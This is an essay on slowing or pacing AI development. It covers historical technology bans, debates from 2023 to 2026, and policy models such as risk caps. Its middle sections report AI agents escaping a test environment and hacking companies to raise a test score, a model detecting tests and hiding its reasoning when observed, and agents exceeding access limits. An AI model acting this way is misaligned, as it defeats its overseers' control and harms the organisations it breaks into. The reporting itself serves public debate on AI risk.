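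Others answered that the disease kills the patient, and that failing to speed up a cure is different from causing harm. Nobody would sue a scientist for retiring a year before making a discovery. But this reply is weaker when applied to a ban on AI development, because the government would be using force to stop scientists who want to continue.

A better reply is that the surgeon's operation in this case endangers everyone else in the hospital. Governments already limit what people may do for their own benefit when it endangers others. The same point limits the comparison with slow drug approval. A dying patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks their own life, so the case for letting them try it is strong. The defender accepted that the case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low.

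## Whether a slowdown could become permanent

Bostrom's advice to pause before launching superintelligence assumes that people can resume afterwards. If they couldn't, a delay meant to make superintelligence safe would prevent it permanently.

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved, even if everyone lived comfortably. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a stagnant society would also be unsafe in the long run. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* criticises longtermists for treating stagnation as little better than extinction, even in a peaceful and sustainable world. People who hold the person-affecting view can accept much of that criticism, although a halt might still deprive them of cures they would have lived to use.

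If a permanent halt is as bad as extinction, even a small chance of one can cancel the benefit of a pause. Suppose a pause would cut the extinction risk from a new technology from 10% to 5%, but has a chance s of becoming permanent. Humanity then reaches a good future with probability (1 − s) × 95%, compared with 90% if nobody pauses. The pause is worth having only if s is below about 5.3%.

Progress advocates have a more immediate fear that rules tighten and seldom loosen. People blame an official who approves a product that kills someone, but hardly anyone notices when a product never appears. In a 2021 review of a book by the engineer Jack Devanney, Crawford described how rules could keep tightening in nuclear power. American rules require operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". If plants become cheaper to build, operators can afford more protection, so the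 regulator can call more protection reasonable, and its cost cancels the saving.

### Stagnation that nobody chooses

Growth could also stop without any rule against it. MacAskill gives the fullest account of this danger in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In the notes, he estimates that each doubling of living standards takes about four times as much research effort as the one before. He also reports that the same research effort in America now yields about one forty-first as much progress as it did in the 1930s. Growth has continued because the number of researchers has risen so fast, and that rise cannot continue if the population shrinks.

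Geruso and Spears report in *With a Whimper* (2023) that population scientists expect the world's population to start falling within the lives of children born today. *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a chapter based on the book *After the Spike*, finds no reason to expect birth rates to return automatically to two children per couple. If couples everywhere had 1.5 children, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the last. After sixteen generations, or roughly 500 years, a population of ten billion would fall to 100 million. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) reports the same figure from MacAskill's book.

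Jones worked out what this does to growth in "The End of Economic Growth?", a paper he first circulated in 2020. In his model, people discover ideas that everyone can use, so fewer people means fewer new ideas. If the population shrinks at a steady yearly rate n, living standards level off. In a simple version of the model,

final level ÷ present level = (1 + b × g ÷ n)^(1/b),

where g is the present growth rate and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. MacAskill's fourfold increase in effort corresponds to b = 2. If growth is now 2% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, living standards rise to √5, or about 2.2 times their present level, and then stop while the population dwindles. Jones also found that a society can act too late. If it waits too long before encouraging larger families, even the best policy from then on may leave it on the shrinking path.

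Jones did not offer this as a forecast, and he noted that automation might keep ideas coming, that medicine might end most deaths, or that groups with high birth rates might come to make up most of the population. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, criticizes MacAskill for relying on such models as a guide to the very long run, and both MacAskill and Jones for not considering what the world would gain by educating everyone to Swiss standards. Education on that scale could greatly increase the number of researchers, but only once, so it would delay the levelling-off without preventing it.

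Stagnation might also perpetuate itself. *Book Review*, Astral Codex Ten's essay on MacAskill's book, describes how people who no longer expect growth become protective of what they have and fight over shares of existing wealth, which makes growth harder to restart. A country that began raising larger families would not benefit economically for hundreds of years. But MacAskill does not expect stagnation to last forever. He argues that without advanced AI, no group could make its values permanent, so some culture would eventually restart growth, perhaps after many thousands of years.

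MacAskill's stagnation is therefore not permanent in Bostrom's sense. Its main danger is that people spend it exposed to nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens without better defences, and still face the risks of later inventions afterwards. Suppose those inventions carry a 20% risk whenever they arrive. A thousand years of stagnation beforehand, with a 0.01% risk each year, would lower the overall chance of survival from 80% to 72%.

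AI is one way out of Jones's trap, which makes a long ban on it more harmful. Jones's other escape routes would remain open without advanced AI, so *Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* goes too far in arguing that a future without it would mean perpetual technological stagnation. But if the population were falling by 1% a year, a society that lifted a ban after 50 years would have 39% fewer people to resume work on AI.

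### How a temporary halt can last

A stopped technology can become harder to restart. Engineers retire or change fields, suppliers close, and nobody trains replacements. Companies that sell the older technology have a reason to defend the ban, and there may be no companies selling the new one to oppose it. People who have heard that a technology is too dangerous to allow may still fear it after the evidence changes.

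Enforcing a ban also gives the enforcers a reason to keep it. An agency with powers to inspect laboratories or computers loses its purpose if the ban ends, and a government may find those powers useful for other things. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a world government strong enough to block dangerous technologies would probably increase existential risk overall.

For a halt to become permanent, these pressures must keep reducing the chance that it ends. If the chance of lifting a ban is 10% every year, only about one ban in 200 lasts 50 years. If the chance starts at 10% but shrinks by a tenth of its value each year, about 36% of bans never end.

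### Recombinant DNA

The pause on genetic engineering ended quickly. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. They also proposed an international meeting, which was held at Asilomar in February 1975. Most of the work could then resume under safety rules. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years. By 1982 Americans could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

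Public fear led to a temporary ban in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After a panel of residents studied the evidence, the council let the work go ahead under local rules in February 1977.

The pause covered only a few experiments, and the scientists who called for it wanted to resume them. It was also too short for anyone to lose skills. Its success is weak evidence about a halt that lasts for decades.

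### Supersonic flight over land

The American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted much longer. In 1964 the government produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City to see how residents would react, and about a quarter said they could not learn to live with them. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed the ban in 1973. It left Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mainly with ocean routes.

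The rule limited speed instead of noise, so a quieter supersonic aircraft would also have been illegal. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to develop one, and without one, few people had reason to demand a new rule. In 2016 Dourado and the economist Samuel Hammond proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit. In January 2025 the company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound and reported that no audible boom reached the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban within 180 days and set a noise standard.

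The 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land is the clearest example of a rule that stayed in force after some of the reasons for it had gone, but it was not the only obstacle. Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971. The 2025 order also shows that political support for such a rule can collapse after half a century. Supersonic travel will take longer to return, because someone still has to build and certify an airliner.

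### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but they completed none of those they ordered during the rest of the decade. Orders had almost stopped by 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 that many people blame. Regulators demanded costly changes to plants after the accident, but electricity demand was already growing much more slowly than the roughly 7% a year seen before the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a project that took a decade.

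Researchers still dispute how much regulation contributed to the rising cost of building nuclear plants. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that construction costs had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea, so rising costs were not inevitable. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that about 70% of the American increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Both changes in safety rules and poor management can raise those costs.

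The loss of skills is easier to see. The two new reactors that opened at Georgia's Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Their builders had to relearn how to manage such a project, and their suppliers had little recent experience. Even so, the older reactors kept running, and nuclear power still supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity. France, South Korea and China also kept building reactors after American orders stopped.

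### Editing the human germline

Genetic changes to the germline (eggs, sperm and early embryos) pass to a person's descendants. In December 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial in which doctors would start a pregnancy with an embryo with such changes. The ban is part of a yearly spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has kept doing. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the ban, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

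The Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed in November 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, and that none expressly permitted them.

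These limits may have lasted for a good reason, because editing can still cause unintended changes that a child would carry for life. But the American ban also covers mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small part of an embryo's DNA to prevent serious inherited disease. Britain legalised it in 2015, and doctors there announced in July 2025 that eight children had been born after the procedure.

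### How Bostrom thinks pauses go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Poorly designed rules may add paperwork without reducing the real dangers. An exemption for national security could move AI research into military programmes with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterwards, and people would have had no practice with the systems in between.

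He also fears that a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. A ban could become permanent even if everyone acted consistently. If the people in charge are healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, a new group with the same preference may have replaced them by the time those decades have passed.

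The danger depends on who pauses and how.

| Kind of pause | What would end it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | That government changes its policy | Work moves to the military or abroad, or the ban lasts too long |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The agreement lapses or breaks down | Work has nowhere to continue, and enforcement may become oppressive |

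Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a political campaign that stigmatises the whole idea of superintelligence. He is more favourable to an agreement between the United States and China to briefly suspend large training runs, with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

### Expiry dates, restart conditions and competition

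People who favour a pause can reply that its rules could include an end date. Those who want to extend the ban, rather than those who want to lift it, would then have to win a new vote. As the germline ban shows, though, renewal is easy when few legislators want the technology back.

A pause could instead end once developers meet a safety condition, but it would never end if nobody could meet that condition. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The country still has no permanent repository for that waste, and a company that wants to build a reactor in California can't create one. A condition works better if developers can satisfy it themselves and an independent body has to judge their evidence by a deadline.

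Competition is a stronger safeguard against a worldwide halt. Bostrom thinks it would probably prevent endless postponement, unless a single dominant developer or an international body had wide discretion over timing. Countries that kept building nuclear reactors, for example, preserved skills that others could later hire. But competition keeps a pause from becoming permanent because some developers continue working through it. A worldwide ban with no gaps would be the most effective at stopping dangerous work and also the hardest to reverse.

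Some longtermists would accept a very long halt under the right conditions. MacAskill has discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first reduce existential risk almost to zero and then avoid irreversible decisions while it worked out what it ought to do. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* examines how people might carry out such a plan badly, in ways he did not intend. Because existential risk would already be very low, a long reflection would be much safer than stopping at today's technology. But somebody would still have to prevent every group from going ahead, possibly for a very long time.

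AI differs from the four historical cases in ways that make a lasting halt less likely. Supersonic flight had few customers to defend it, whereas businesses and governments already depend on AI and expect large gains from better systems. Researchers could keep their skills by working on existing models, and software does not decay as an unused supply chain does. A ban on powerful systems also becomes harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper.

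The main exception is a strict global regime built on control of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. None of the four cases involved such a regime. The oldest of these restrictions is only about half a century old, so the cases show that a halt can last for decades but not how likely one is to last for centuries.

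## The dispute over the pace of AI development

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that brought the argument over speed to a wide public. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4 (recounted in the blog Really Duck Soup, 2025). They wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable (reproduced in Longterm Wiki). No leading company paused. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and he wrote in *Time* that governments should halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely.

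Cowen took the opposite view in a blog post the same month. He argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody could have foreseen what the printing press would do, so he distrusted people who reasoned their way to a fear of extinction. He expected large benefits, including help against other existential risks. He also thought that waiting would let China take the lead, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. The argument from uncertainty is weak, because not knowing what a technology will do is no evidence that it is safe. Cowen has kept returning to the argument about China, which doesn't depend on the argument from uncertainty.

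### Andreessen and Crawford

Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder. He also said that a long campaign against technology had drawn on ideas such as existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics. He did not weigh the deaths that delay might cause against any chance of catastrophe.

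Crawford shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but treats risk as an engineering problem that people have to work on. In 2024 he told Collier that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was something like an Underwriters Laboratories for AI. He wanted society to harden itself against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not they came from AI. But he opposed any worldwide tracking of chips, and he opposed licences and approval before release. He warned effective altruists that they could become "neo-Luddites" in practice if they ignored how such proposals worked out in politics.

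Collier replied that competent regulators can be good for an industry, as they have been in aviation. She also admitted that her side could repeat the mistake of the 1970s antinuclear movement. The movement's fears grew out of reasonable worries about nuclear weapons, but it helped cause what she called a terrible overregulation of nuclear power.

### A proposed ban, and the view that AI is normal technology

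Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers train AI systems without designing the systems' goals, so a system can behave well in training and still have goals its makers never intended. They say a superintelligence with such goals would take the resources people need to live, leaving no chance to try again. They proposed a treaty under which an international authority would monitor anyone holding more than a handful of advanced chips. Governments would also have to be willing to destroy data centres that broke the rules.

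A month later, the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. The organisers reported that 64% of people in their own poll agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already disputed the assumptions behind such proposals in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity but to take decades to change the economy, because new methods have to become useful products, which people and organisations then have to adopt. They think people can stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They recommend making society more resilient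 and reducing uncertainty. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow economic growth from AI, since a hospital, for example, may need ten years to reorganise itself around the technology. Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, because a terrorist who wants help designing a virus needs only access to a capable model.

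Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the nonprofit Forethought Research, was more concerned with a stage that might come soon, when AI companies could run thousands or millions of copies of a system that does research as well as a top scientist. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes him as saying that this is when "it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". People who opposed a pause in 2023 could accept this view, because it concerns a later and more dangerous stage.

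### How the companies came round

The most important person to change his position was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His long essay on the risks of AI, published in January 2026, ended with the words "We have no time to lose". Häggström read the essay as a defence of going full speed ahead. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

In July, between the two essays, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of speed, said the incident had forced the company to pause training and that the world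 might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about extinction, reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and cites a count of the early signatures.

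| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Only a small percentage of employees signed, so the letter is poor evidence of what most of them think, but the seniority of those who did is good evidence that the companies' leaders take the danger seriously.

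Soares welcomed the letter but thought it understated the danger. He said experts disagreed over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it immediately. One OpenAI employee who signed, known online as viemccoy, promised accelerationist followers to fight to keep any pause temporary.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents would already do in a misaligned swarm, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

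Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

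Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support, though they did not necessarily mean the same thing by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about accidents inside the companies, where the July attack began.

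### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held some work back. OpenAI wrote in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers had told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe. Astra recognised about half the time that someone was testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

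Later that month an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. By the end of September OpenAI had also shelved the next version of Astra. Reuters reported that in tests that version had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

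These pauses show that a company can stop for weeks, even at some loss, but they are weak evidence that companies could stop for a year. Rodriguez notes that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to take customers, investors and researchers, and that OpenAI's rules let it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. In *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, Devor cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees he was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not coordinate.

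### Opposition in Washington, Beijing and Silicon Valley

President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

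Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models ("Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns", ETV Bharat, September 2026). His position relies on each company to recognise danger and act alone, which Altman and Amodei say competition makes too hard.

Some politicians wanted more caution than Trump did. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinating the pace of AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

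### Since October

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hassabis's support for pacing had evidently not slowed Google's releases, though these are weak evidence of how fast a company trains its next model.

In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a similar proposal, and found Anthropic's first explanations unconvincing. On 30 November, Amodei set out his own principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked Congress to set a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January,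 to improve its security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay.

Representative Greg Casar answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. Their ban would go further than the 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift the prohibition once its conditions were met.

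Amodei justifies Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a good safety practice, people who care about it prefer to work there, and rivals copy the practice to keep up. He acknowledges that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic thereby draws others into a race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices remain inadequate.

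Suppose a careful company would build superintelligence with a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless one with a 10% risk. If only the careless company is in the race, the risk is 10%. If both compete and each is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 7.5%. But if competition makes the careless company hurry enough to raise its risk above 15%, the careful company has made the world more dangerous by taking part. Amodei can point to practices that rivals have copied, but these do not show how much Anthropic has sped up those rivals.

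### What progress writers said in 2026

The Institute for Progress moved closest to the existential-risk scholars. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, published on the economics blogger Noah Smith's site, Tim Fist and Saif Khan take the employees' letter seriously but do not endorse slowing down now. They find good evidence that AI is getting better at research. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Fist and Khan add that shortages of computing power or data might keep overall progress at its present speed.

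Fist and Khan therefore recommend "low-regret" steps, which would prepare the government to control the pace of AI research if it has to and would have few downsides if the danger proves exaggerated. They think good preparation might even let AI advance and spread faster than it does today. Smith, who introduced their essay, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses.

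Cowen did not change his position. He argued in a March column for *The Free Press*, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", that America's enemies would not slow AI development even if America did. Around August, he answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or greatly slow AI.

He nevertheless expects its economic effects to be modest. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argued that much of the economy, including government and the industries it subsidises, will be slow to use AI well. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarises a talk in which he said he expected AI to raise yearly growth from about 2% to about 2.5%.

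If the extra half-point of growth in that forecast arrived a year late, income would remain about 0.5% lower from then on. That loss is small compared with the benefit of even a modest reduction in the risk of extinction. Cowen's case against pacing therefore depends mainly on his belief that rivals would carry on and his doubt that anyone can predict the danger.

He has also challenged people who fear AI to say what investments follow from their view. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that they have mostly advised buying shares in companies such as Nvidia, because they expect AI to become enormously powerful. Those who also fear extinction have no obvious way to profit from that fear, since no one would be alive to collect the money, so share prices are poor evidence about the risk of extinction.

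James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, has taken a position close to Cowen's. He listed economic bottlenecks that would slow AI's effects, including the years firms need to reorganise, in *AI anxiety* in February. He wrote in *FP! Week In Review #41* in July that new restraints in America would delight Chinese AI companies and the Chinese Communist Party.

Other supporters of rapid progress were more willing to prepare for a slowdown. In June, Dean Ball complained that every week of delay before a model's release reduced the short period in which its developer could recover the cost of training it (quoted in Willison, 2026). A month later, by then at OpenAI, he signed the employees' letter. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Venkatesh Rao went further in *The Accelerationist Case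 for Frontier Pacing* (2026), whose tagline is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Progress writers disagree about AI, but less than Andreessen and Yudkowsky do. Fist and Khan think the government should prepare the means to slow AI down, while Cowen doubts that much could slow it and Pethokoukis thinks American restraints would please Chinese AI companies. Crawford's 2024 position is compatible with testing and preparation, though he would probably object to any rule that let an agency approve or block each new model.

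### The rivalry with China

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If only America slowed down by a year or two, China would overtake it.

He wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also stop unauthorised distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying, slower American progress would slow them too. But Chinese officials are likely to see these restrictions as hostile, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

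The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants the United States and China to accept limits that each can verify. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group aims to spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade rather than a single year. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This shows that they can cooperate on AI to some extent, but reporting incidents is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

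The argument about rivalry also weakens as the technology becomes more dangerous. America has a reason to build powerful AI first if the main danger is that China will use it against other countries, but it matters much less which country builds a superintelligence if the main danger is that nobody can control it.

### Cures and safety research

People who want speed and people who want safety both have reasons to want better AI models, which might cure diseases and help researchers make AI safe. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He expects far more from AI than Cowen does and thinks a year's delay would lose far more cures, but of the two, he is the one asking for a slowdown.

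Some evidence suggests that AI can already help with safety. Fist and Khan describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the researchers. Anthropic ran the test itself and compared the models with only two people, but the result supports Amodei's claim that time is worth more now than it was in 2023.

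Another reason to go further before stopping is that better models might do better safety research. But the same models can also speed up the work that makes AI more powerful. They improve safety only if developers use enough of them for safety research and can check the results, since a misaligned model might do the research badly without anyone noticing.

### Who would set the pace

Both faster development and an attempt to slow it could concentrate power. Fist and Khan note that companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress became ten times as fast, the same delay would leave the public much further behind, and one company might gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion.

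Critics of pacing fear the people who would enforce it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling regulators. He also thinks large companies would write the rules and shut out new competitors. His concerns are close to Crawford's fear of licensing and surveillance, but the rules might affect Le Pogam's own business.

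In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, a critic of technology companies, supports regulation but does not think Amodei should design it, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his proposals carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong, and Anthropic will probably lose money by delaying its own next model.

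Models that anyone can download and modify would spread power more widely, but the pace of their development is harder to control because developers cannot withdraw them once released. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending such models, although it says it has never wanted to ban them.

### Which disagreements are about values

Yudkowsky, Soares and Amodei all want humanity to survive, but they disagree about whether developers can make the danger small. Amodei thinks they can if they are careful and have enough time, while Soares doubts that security measures or oversight would restrain a system that could improve itself. Cowen and the Institute for Progress both value growth highly and differ mainly over whether a government could usefully slow AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic measures because they expect AI to develop differently, not because they care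 less about catastrophe.

Häggström's dispute with the Bostrom of 2026 over future generations and consent is more about values. Some objections to pacing also rest partly on values, since a person may accept more danger to avoid giving a government or company control over a whole technology.

How much these values matter depends on the size of the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the wait should end when the risk falls to about 19% under Bostrom's formula, which counts only people now alive, or about 1% under Binder's, which counts only humanity's survival. Almost all of Soares's 2–20% range lies between these thresholds, so people who agree on a figure in that range can still disagree about whether to wait. At the 90% risk that Soares considers plausible, waiting is better under both formulas.

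## What a delay in AI could buy, and under which rules

People who decide to wait still have to settle what companies may do in the meantime and when the wait ends. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed tying pauses to safety tests, while most of the public argument that year was about whether to pause at all. If a developer's model failed a set of these tests, that developer would stop certain research and other developers would stop related work. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

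By late 2026, people who disagreed about slowing AI down were designing similar rules. The Institute for Progress describes pacing as an "if-then" policy. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If research crossed that threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should be able to restrain AI when safety requires it, but accepts that new evidence could make the restraints available in practice a bad idea overall.

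### Four ways to slow a company down

About a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four tentative options for the US government. The options mostly limit how companies use compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity that run them.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their compute to serve customers with existing models. They could still stockpile training data for later.
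- **Minimum compute shares.** Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, for example. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
- **A lag.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before it helped to build its successors.
- **A risk cap.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below about 1% a month.

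Minimum compute shares are difficult in practice because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

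The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be best, because companies could meet it by making their systems safer as well as by slowing down. Its figure of 1% per company per month comes from a worked example with three leading companies. The example assumes that getting from AI that can do all of a company's software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap would reduce this risk to about 40%. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk is about 0.95% per company per month. If the cap stretched development to 30 months, the same total risk would allow only about 0.57%.

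The group admits that 1% is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Assessors would also have to judge a danger that nobody can measure directly, while companies pressed them for low estimates. A government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked.

### How Gan's model works

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this example into a model. An AI company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and total compute doubles every six months. Capability research makes models stronger, and stronger models speed up the research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. The monthly hazard rate is

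[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model. The first term in the brackets is the state risk of using such a model, and the second is the transition risk of making it stronger. Adding 0.69 to S halves both.

The government promises to cap the monthly hazard at 4.9% for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

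Both promises can hold only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. In the scenario, a company that put all its compute into safety research would add 0.236 to S each month and would need

4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

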